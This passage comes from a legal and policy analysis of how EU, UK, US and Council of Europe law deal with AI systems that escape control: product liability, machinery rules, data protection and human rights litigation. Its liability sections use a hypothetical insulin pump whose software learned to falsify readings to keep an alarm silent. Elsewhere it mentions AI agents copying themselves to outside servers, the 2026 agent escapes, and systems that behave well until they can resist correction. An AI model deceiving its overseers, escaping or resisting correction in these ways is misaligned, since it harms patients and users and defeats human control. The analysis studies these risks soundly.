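In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that such decisions "may be" based solely on automated processing, but only on the three existing grounds. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made much the same objection.

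That change was probably smaller than it looked, since allowing something only in three cases is not very different from banning it except in three cases. Another part of the proposal mattered more in practice. A company can automate a decision without consent if automation is necessary for a contract, and under the authorities' guidelines it is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The Commission would have let companies rely on this ground even when a human could have made the decision. Companies would still have had to offer human intervention afterwards, so some staff would have needed to know the work. But far fewer would have done it every day, and people tend to lose skills they use only for appeals.

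A Council of the EU draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In May, the Council circulated another draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which brought back a revised Article 22 that again began with the right not to be subject to such decisions. Recital 38 of that draft still appears to let a company automate a contractual decision that a human could make. In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

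The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet adopted its own and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The two institutions cannot begin negotiating until Parliament adopts a position, and the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

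The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further in loosening the rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, a test that in the EU still comes from guidelines and court cases rather than statute.

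## Product liability and machine safety rules

Product law applies when something a business has sold turns out to be dangerous, so it seems a better fit for a machine that nobody can control than data protection law, which applies when a computer assesses somebody. Its liability rules determine who pays after an accident, and its safety rules set out what makers must do before a sale. Politicians and scholars have argued mostly about liability, but the safety rules for machinery come closer to requiring control.

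### A faulty insulin pump under the 1985 directive

The Council of the European Communities adopted common liability rules in *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), after the thalidomide disaster had shown how hard it was for people injured by a product to get compensation. Under the directive, a claimant has to prove damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect".

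Suppose a company sells an insulin pump whose software sets the dose. The developers wanted it to keep patients' blood sugar in a safe range, but in training they scored it by how rarely the low-sugar alarm sounded. The software learned to keep the alarm quiet. In every test the only way to do that was to dose correctly, so it passed them all. After release, a patient pairs the pump with a new sensor that lets the software adjust the calibration. The software shifts the readings upwards, the alarm stays silent, and the patient collapses and spends a month in hospital.

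The patient can easily prove damage. A pump that hides low blood sugar is also plainly less safe than anyone would expect, but it is harder to prove that the pump hid it, because its log shows normal readings. The patient would need the hospital's blood test and an expert who could work out why it differs from the log. The company could also dispute causation by blaming a missed meal or hard exercise.

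If the patient gets that far, the company has two defences worth trying. One is to show that the defect probably did not exist when the company put the pump into circulation. This should fail if the software has not changed since the sale, because it already had the same aim then. But if the software keeps learning from each patient, the company can argue that the aim developed later.

It can also plead the development risk defence, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice set a demanding standard by holding producers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the rest of the industry was doing. The court's adviser had given the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could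 not be expected to read.

The company would argue that no available test could have revealed the pump's aim. The patient would have a good reply in *A v National Blood Authority*, an English case from 2001. Transfusions had infected the claimants with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they could not tell which bags did. The High Court held that the defence covers unknown risks, but not a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular item.

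On that reasoning, the patient could point out that researchers had described systems learning the wrong goal years earlier, as the coin-collecting agent did. The company would answer that hepatitis is a specific contaminant, whereas misalignment is a broad category, and that nobody had ever seen this aim in a pump. It might also cite the review by Uuk and colleagues, which found the evidence for wrongly learned goals only weakly plausible. Courts in other countries need not follow the English ruling, so the outcome is uncertain. The patient probably has the better argument, at least against a developer that trained its system on a score standing in for the real goal, because such a developer has reason to know what kind of failure is possible even if it can't predict the specific one.

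The 1985 directive also let countries remove the defence altogether, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

### The same pump under the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary. The 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. The new directive changes nearly every step of the patient's claim:

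| Step in the claim | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | Yes for the pump, disputed for software sold separately | Yes for both, even if the software runs in the cloud |
| What affects whether it is defective? | The safety people could expect when it went into circulation | Also its ability to keep learning, and the time at which it leaves the maker's control |
| Who must produce evidence? | Left to national law | The company, once the claim is plausible |
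| Must the patient prove defect and cause in full? | Yes | No, if proof would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |
| Can the company argue that the defect arose later? | Yes | Not if it comes from software within the maker's control |
| Can the company argue that nobody could have known? | Yes, unless the country has removed the defence | Yes, with the same exception, but later knowledge may count while the maker keeps control |

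The help with evidence is probably the most valuable change. A court can order the company to hand over its test results and training records in a form the patient can understand. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove. If another law requires the pump to keep a log and it has none, the court must presume the pump is defective. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

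The directive also deals with learning much more directly. The Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to a product's ability "to continue to learn after deployment". Legislators widened this to include acquiring new features. They also wrote in recital 32 that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour", a description that fits the pump very well, should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

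But recitals create no duties, and Article 11 keeps the development risk defence, so the patient's case may still fail where it was weakest under the 1985 directive. Later victims are better placed. Once somebody has explained the first patient's collapse, the company will struggle to plead ignorance when a second patient is hurt, even if it sold both pumps on the same day, because it could have sent out an update in the meantime.

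"Control" has an unusual meaning in these rules. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or has agreed to the addition of components, even if the product doesn't follow instructions. The manufacturer is barred from arguing that a defect arose later, but only while the software is within its control. If an AI system copied itself to a stranger's server, where its maker could no longer update it, and then developed a new dangerous behavior, the maker could make that argument again. The victim would have to reply that the real defect was the system's tendency to escape, which existed from the start. That is a good reply, but the law on dangerous animals would not require a comparable argument from someone bitten by an escaped tiger.

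Many losses remain outside the directive, which compensates only natural persons and their heirs or insurers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost data. It excludes property used only for work, data used even partly for work, and purely financial losses. If an AI agent wiped a company's production database, the company would have to sue under its contract or national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, contrasts the new liability of firms that sell AI agents under their own brand with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses an agent causes.

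A company is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may well not cover harm that an AI system causes while its developer is still testing it, although the developer's commercial use of its own system could count as putting it into service.

Countries were slow to adopt the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from summer 2026, found that seven countries, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and five others, including Spain, had made no known public progress.

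### Machines that keep learning

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which will apply from January 2027, aims to prevent machines from injuring people. Like other EU product rules, it bases risk assessment largely on a machine's intended purpose, which is the use its maker specifies. It also has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which in practice mostly means those that use machine learning.

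The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe. Most machines also need an emergency stop. Together these requirements come close to the European code's later definition of control as the ability to direct, modify and shut down a model. Parliament asked for human control "at all times" in 2017 without saying who should provide it. These rules require the manufacturer to provide it before it can lawfully sell the machine.

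The regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions made by software that performs safety functions. These must be kept for one year so that authorities can check compliance. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must assess it before sale. A presence detector that learns to recognise people near a cutting machine would need this assessment, but a learning system that plans the cutter's route would need it only if it also performed a safety function.

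In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission listed five concerns: robots working beside people, machines connected to networks, software updates that change how a machine behaves, the difficulty of assessing machine learning before sale, and autonomous machines without a driver. The fourth is close to the problem of the pump. The others mostly concern people being crushed or hit, or machines being hacked. The Commission was not discussing machines that resist correction.

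The proposal would have required outside assessment for any AI system that performed a safety function. Legislators narrowed the requirement to systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. That was sensible, because the Commission's broad definition of AI at the time could have included fairly simple programs. The narrower requirement also fits the problem the Commission had identified, that a maker cannot easily test a machine for behaviour it will learn later.

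The regulation requires manufacturers to assess only those hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and the alarm-silencing aim was neither foreseen nor intended. It also applies only to machinery, which has moving parts, and to safety components for machinery. An AI agent that works only on computers is therefore not covered unless it is sold as a safety component. As a result, the EU's most specific duty to keep learning machines correctable applies to a warehouse robot but not to the software agents that worried people by 2026.

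### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the directive was meant to help victims of AI-related damage who sued under national fault-based laws. Those laws let people and businesses claim compensation from anyone whose carelessness has harmed them.

A victim would have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output or failure had led to the damage. A court could then have presumed the link between the carelessness and the system's behaviour, which is often the hardest part to prove. It could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion article in The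 Parliament Magazine, gives damage in a professional context as an example of a loss that the product rules do not cover.

The proposal would have helped the owner of the wiped database more than the patient with the pump. If the pump's developers had run every reasonable test, they would not have been at fault, so the presumption would not have applied.

Legislators paused work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it, citing the lack of agreement. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, telling Parliament there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

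Parliament was divided. Its rapporteur, Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting the warning about human survival from the robotics resolution, wanted to harmonise 27 national liability laws and asked the Commission to revive the directive. In May 2025 the Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. In December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

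A study for Parliament, published in July 2025, had meanwhile concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, the study recommended a separate system of strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault. This would have been much better for the patient than the withdrawn proposal.

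The argument returned after the agent escapes of 2026. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said several members of Parliament, including Voss, thought the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that would cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the product directive exempts companies that have not yet marketed or used a system commercially. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But Brando Benifei, a former negotiator of the Act, has pointed out that its fines go to the authorities and do not compensate victims.

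### Claims against American chatbot makers

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, and the main AI cases so far have been about chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a verdict.

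In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Seven similar suits followed in November 2025.

These cases matter to the families and to anyone who wants courts to treat software as a product. They have less to do with loss of control, since the companies could modify or shut down their chatbots at any time. A newer suit is more relevant to loss of control. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI faces a claim over attacks by its own agents, and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

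In many states, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient with the pump could show this, because the developers could have scored the software on laboratory measurements of blood sugar instead of on alarms. A claimant would find it harder to show for a very capable general model whose hidden aims nobody knows how to remove. The only safer alternative might be to withhold the model from release, and courts seldom accept that a whole category of product should not exist.

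The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would establish that AI systems are products and let individuals and attorneys general sue their developers in federal court. It would cover psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury, making it broader in that respect than the European directive, but a lawsuit would still require that someone had been harmed. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. It was not among the enacted laws on Steptoe's August 2026 list, and like the job-reporting bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

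Some scholars would not require proof of a defect. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) argues that courts already have a suitable rule, which makes people who engage in extremely dangerous activities, such as blasting, pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The rule would cover testing because it does not depend on a sale. Courts are reluctant to apply it to common activities, and using AI has become very common. Training and testing the most powerful models is still uncommon, so a court could reasonably limit the rule to those activities.

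### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Deterrence works if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, Kovac (2021) argues that deterrence may fail when AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, because the people responsible could not afford the damages. Lawyers call such defendants "judgment-proof". Kovac draws on a model by the economist Steven Shavell that shows how large the effect can be.

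In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on safety, and *p(x)* is the remaining chance of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best if the company minimises *x + p(x)h*, its spending plus the expected harm. But if the company's assets *y* are smaller than *h*, it can lose only *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)y* and spends too little.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Its probability is 1 per cent if the company spends nothing on safety, and 1 per cent divided by (1 + *x*) if it spends *x* million dollars. The best amount to spend is then $99 million, which cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000. A company with assets of $10 billion would spend only $9 million, leaving a risk of 1 in 1,000. The disaster is ten times as likely as it would be if the company spent $99 million, even though the company is behaving rationally and the law holds it fully liable.

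The EU directive forbids caps on liability, but this cannot make a bankrupt company pay. It allows but does not require countries to set up schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", to compensate victims when the liable company is bankrupt. An extreme catastrophe might leave no claimants or courts.

Nuclear power raised this problem long before AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the American Price-Anderson Act has limited the industry's liability since 1957 and guaranteed victims quick compensation. It adds that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. Both European product directives exclude nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. Governments therefore never relied on ordinary product liability for nuclear accidents, and they also license and inspect reactors.

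Liability still has an advantage over regulation, because a developer usually knows more about its systems than any official does, and a company that expects to pay for harm will look for dangers that no legislator has thought of. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil sees this as a reason to repair liability instead of abandoning it. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller harm came close to being a disaster whose damages nobody could pay, even if the developer had not been reckless.

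In the example above, suppose the same fault causes 10,000 small accidents for every disaster. A court would add one ten-thousandth of $1 trillion, or $100 million, to the award for each small accident. The company could afford that, and over many accidents it would expect to pay for the whole risk. If safety spending prevented small accidents and disasters in the same proportion, the company would choose to spend the full $99 million under this rule. Weil's proposal is clever because it collects the money before a disaster that the company, the claimant or the court might not survive.

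Judges and juries would also have to estimate how many small accidents to expect for each disaster, which nobody knows because no such disaster has happened. If the true ratio were 1,000 to 1, each award should be $1 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $100 million on top of $1 million in compensation for an injury would be a hundred times. Most continental European systems do not award punitive damages at all.

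Like any liability rule, the proposal also applies only when someone has been harmed, so it could not cover a case in which engineers stop an escaped system before it does harm. The method also depends on small accidents giving warning of large ones. That is a reasonable assumption for erratic or poorly tested systems, but a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would cause few small accidents, so its developer would pay little in damages until it was too late to correct the system.

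Interest in stricter liability nevertheless grew in the autumn of 2026. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes its model can't recall it or supervise its use, which makes the open-source objection serious but also makes the release riskier. A developer that gives up the ability to correct a model has a weak claim to be excused from what the model does afterwards.

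Kovac concludes in favor of efficient safety regulation before harm occurs. This seems right for disasters whose damages would exceed any company's assets, though liability remains useful for the far more common accidents that a company can pay for.

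## Fundamental rights, from the EU expert group to the Council of Europe convention

A claim for a defective product succeeds only after somebody has suffered an injury or a loss. But a court can find that a government has violated a fundamental right, such as privacy or equality, even if the person was unharmed and lost no money. Rights law might therefore work better for a machine that is out of control but has not yet hurt anyone. In 2018, rights law also became the starting point for EU policy on AI, through a group of experts. In the last hour of their last meeting, they were still arguing about machines as capable as people.

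### What the expert group kept and cut

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members for non-binding ethics guidelines and then for policy recommendations. The members came from companies, universities and civil society. They based the guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, calls this choice an important step towards common ground.

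AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, listed several "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The last covered artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgments and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, a self-improving system could build a more powerful successor, and the result "might lose alignment with human values" even if the designers had put those values in carefully.

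That is a fair short description of misalignment. The group did not ask whether anyone could still switch the system off. It admitted in the draft that its members disagreed about the whole passage, and it asked the public for views.

The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 people had commented. This is what happened to the passage:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
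|---|---|---|
| Position | First chapter, on rights and principles | A list of examples after the last chapter |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Three, each with its own footnote | One footnote with a list, which adds that many people find them unrealistic |
| How a system might lose its alignment | Explained in a footnote | Absent |
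| What to do | Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the topics regularly |

The expert group kept a footnote but removed the explanation, which was the most useful part of the section. The European Parliament had done much the same to Mady Delvaux's recital two years earlier. Klöver and Fanta go too far when they write in *No red lines*, an article republished by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that the section had "disappeared completely", since they quote the surviving footnote themselves.

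The group renamed its "red lines" before it published the December draft, so comparing the two published versions does not show the change. It had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to list uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, facial recognition and disguised AI systems. The December draft kept all four but called them "concerns". The Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a copy of a 2019 *Wired* article, quotes a Microsoft director who praised the group for choosing that word over "red lines".

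In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left. This was true of the list, but the final text added a stopping rule of sorts, firmer than anything in the December draft. The group wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form". The rule's weakness is that the company building the system decides whether it applies.

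The guidelines also became more practical about control. The draft listed human oversight as one of ten requirements in alphabetical order, and the group wanted more testing for systems with more autonomy. The final version put "human agency and oversight" first of seven, and the group wanted more testing the less oversight a human could exercise. The final testing rule is better because a system with a narrow job can still be hard to supervise. The final text also had a trial checklist, which included a question for developers about whether they had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. The trial ended in December 2019, and the group published a finished, voluntary checklist in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

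### Who wanted the changes

Metzinger blamed industry. By his count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, by including lobbyists. Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant encouraging ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

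Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had helped Metzinger prepare text near the end of the process, but none of it was adopted. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström agreed with Metzinger that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

Other members saw it differently. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, said the work had been balanced and that Europe needed to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC had named her as the person who made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Mark Coeckelbergh, also a philosopher, had no connection with that lobby. In *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines*, Coeckelbergh (2019) wrote that he was proud to have contributed.

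Industry pressure explains the red lines fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for the long-term passage. Smuha reports that members' views on AGI often did not split between companies and everyone else. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they could not agree that AGI was one. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Jaan Tallinn, a member with obvious sympathy for the passage, came from the technology business, where he had been an early Skype engineer. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that he had also co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

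The group had to adopt its text by consensus, so a few determined members could block a passage, and a footnote recording the disagreement is roughly what one would expect to remain. Smuha worked for the Commission and had some reason to present the process as a success. But she also reports, and it is easy to check, that every member signed and nobody used the right to publish a dissent. Metzinger was among those who signed, and two years later he told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German university magazine, that the basic European idea was exactly right.

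### How a rights claim works

A rights case usually has four parts: somebody who holds the right, an interference with it, a test of whether the interference was justified, and a remedy. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a case in Wales that shows all four.

In December 2017, police in Cardiff probably scanned Bridges's face with a camera, compared it with a watchlist and deleted the data almost at once. He had a right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The scan interfered with that right, although it lasted less than a second and had no consequences for him. The police therefore had to show that the interference had a proper basis in law and was proportionate to its aim. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it had no such basis, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.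 As a remedy, the court declared the scanning unlawful.

The judges also found that the police had broken British equality law by never checking whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. Nobody had injured Bridges, taken his job or sold him a faulty product, so most of the framings legislators had used for robots would not have covered his case.

The Dutch government combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. It kept the risk model secret and did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them, so they could hardly challenge it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

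Human rights law is hard to use to prevent a loss of control. Suppose a teacher in Ghent believes that a company is about to train a model that nobody will be able to shut down, and goes to court over the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, accepts cases only from victims, and the teacher is in no more danger than anyone else. Nothing has happened yet that a judge could call an interference. Because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states and the company is private, the teacher has to argue that Belgium failed to protect people from it. The justification test is also hard to apply, since a court would normally weigh a known intrusion against a known purpose, and here both the size of the danger and its probability are in dispute. The teacher would need an order to stop the training, because compensation would not be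 a real remedy.

Gradual loss of control is a little easier to describe in the language of rights, because rights already protect autonomy. Armin Grunwald of the German Ethics Council, quoted in Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word*, warned of a "creeping loss of human autonomy and freedom" as people delegate decisions to AI. But a claimant would still need a particular act to complain about, and a gradual loss rarely provides one.

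### What the climate cases change

Climate change has the same features: it threatens everyone, its worst effects lie in the future, and no single government or company causes it. Lawyers long assumed, partly wrongly, that these features made it unsuitable for human rights courts.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming, which makes heatwaves more frequent and more dangerous at their age. Four of the women also complained individually. On 9 April 2024 the Strasbourg court rejected the four women's complaints because none had shown intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for individual protection. But it accepted the association's complaint and held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8. The teacher in Ghent would therefore probably lose alone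 but might get further as part of an association.

The court also relaxed the test for causation. The women had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better Swiss policy would have prevented any particular heatwave. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a small country with no major developer could not escape responsibility simply by arguing that its own rules would make little difference.

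The judges chose not to decide whether the right to life applied. Older cases on that right may be more useful for AI, because they concern dangerous activities. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private. People worried about loss of control want roughly this kind of licensing and supervision for the most capable models.

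In that case the explosion had already happened. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019), ordering the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Under Strasbourg case law a state must act against a "real and immediate" risk to life, and the Dutch judges read "immediate" to mean that the risk threatens people directly, even if it takes decades to materialise. In January 2025 the Strasbourg court held in *Cannavacciuolo v Italy*, a case about toxic waste near Naples, that Italy had a duty to protect residents even though scientists could not be certain how the pollution had affected any one of them.

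In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found part of the national climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The court reasoned that the delay already endangered people's future freedom, since they would later face drastic restrictions on how they lived. A lawyer could try the same argument about gradual loss of control, if a government lets its own staff lose the ability to do without AI systems.

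Still, there are serious reasons to doubt that a court would extend these rulings to AI soon. The Strasbourg judges stressed that climate change was a special case and that they had adapted their rules on associations to it. They relied on reports that scientists had written and governments had approved line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found experts deeply divided over loss of control. The court could also fault Switzerland for failing to calculate how many tonnes of carbon it could still emit, but nobody knows what a government should measure to show that it is keeping AI under control.

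Foreign companies are a further problem. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court refused to hear six young Portuguese people's complaints against 32 countries other than Portugal, because the six were not within those countries' jurisdiction. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and neither country is bound by the Convention.

A rights court may therefore be able to hear a case about a shared future danger. The evidence is now a bigger obstacle than the number of people at risk. The claim most likely to succeed is that a state with no rules at all for an activity recognised as dangerous has failed to protect life. Most EU governments could answer that they have the AI Act, and judges usually give governments wide discretion over how they protect people. Even a successful claim may not change what a government does. After Switzerland lost a climate case at the European Court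 of Human Rights, both chambers of its parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Strasbourg court belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, according to Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. On 17 May 2024, they adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the first binding international treaty on AI.

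Two committees worked on the convention. The first published a feasibility study in December 2020 that treated human oversight as a way to protect people's freedom and autonomy, much the same concern as in data protection law. The second began negotiating the treaty in 2022. Early in 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States, it moved the drafting into a group open only to countries that might sign, which excluded the NGOs that had been taking part. Outsiders therefore know much more about how the text changed than about who argued for what.

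The January 2023 draft had an article on transparency and oversight and another on safety, and both survived in some form. Article 8 requires countries to have "adequate" oversight, suited to the context and the risks. Under the official commentary, this can include audits and codes of practice as well as human supervision. The safety article became one on reliability, and it requires countries only to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability.

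The treaty never mentions loss of control. It could cover the risk indirectly through Article 16, which requires countries to have measures to identify and reduce AI's actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A system that nobody could stop might well threaten the right to life. The same article requires each country to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses. The treaty therefore provides for red lines like Metzinger's, but leaves each government to draw its own. Under the non-binding assessment method that the committee adopted in November 2024, assessors consider how reversible a harm would be, which ought to give a permanent loss of control higher priority.

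The exceptions are large:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, provided these comply with international law.
- For private companies acting on their own behalf, a country can apply the treaty's principles and obligations or choose other suitable measures.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

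The defence and security exceptions matter because armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to want systems that act quickly with little supervision. The research exception is better than it first looks, because its last clause brings a test back under the treaty if the test has the *potential* to interfere with rights, even before any harm occurs. A developer could reply that a properly isolated test has no such potential, but a flaw in the isolation might become clear only when it failed.

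The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. A signatory is not bound until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year later, it still had too few ratifications to take effect.

### Present harms and future ones

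Many people who work on AI and rights dislike talk of losing control and think it hides the harm that AI systems already do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored present problems such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected to its picture of AI as an independent force, because people and companies decide what to build and should answer for it. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it is less helpful for a case in which a company made the decisions and then could not reverse them.

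In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, using experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about these immediate harms overall. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show whether such talk distracts legislators, who have limited time and limited space in a legal text.

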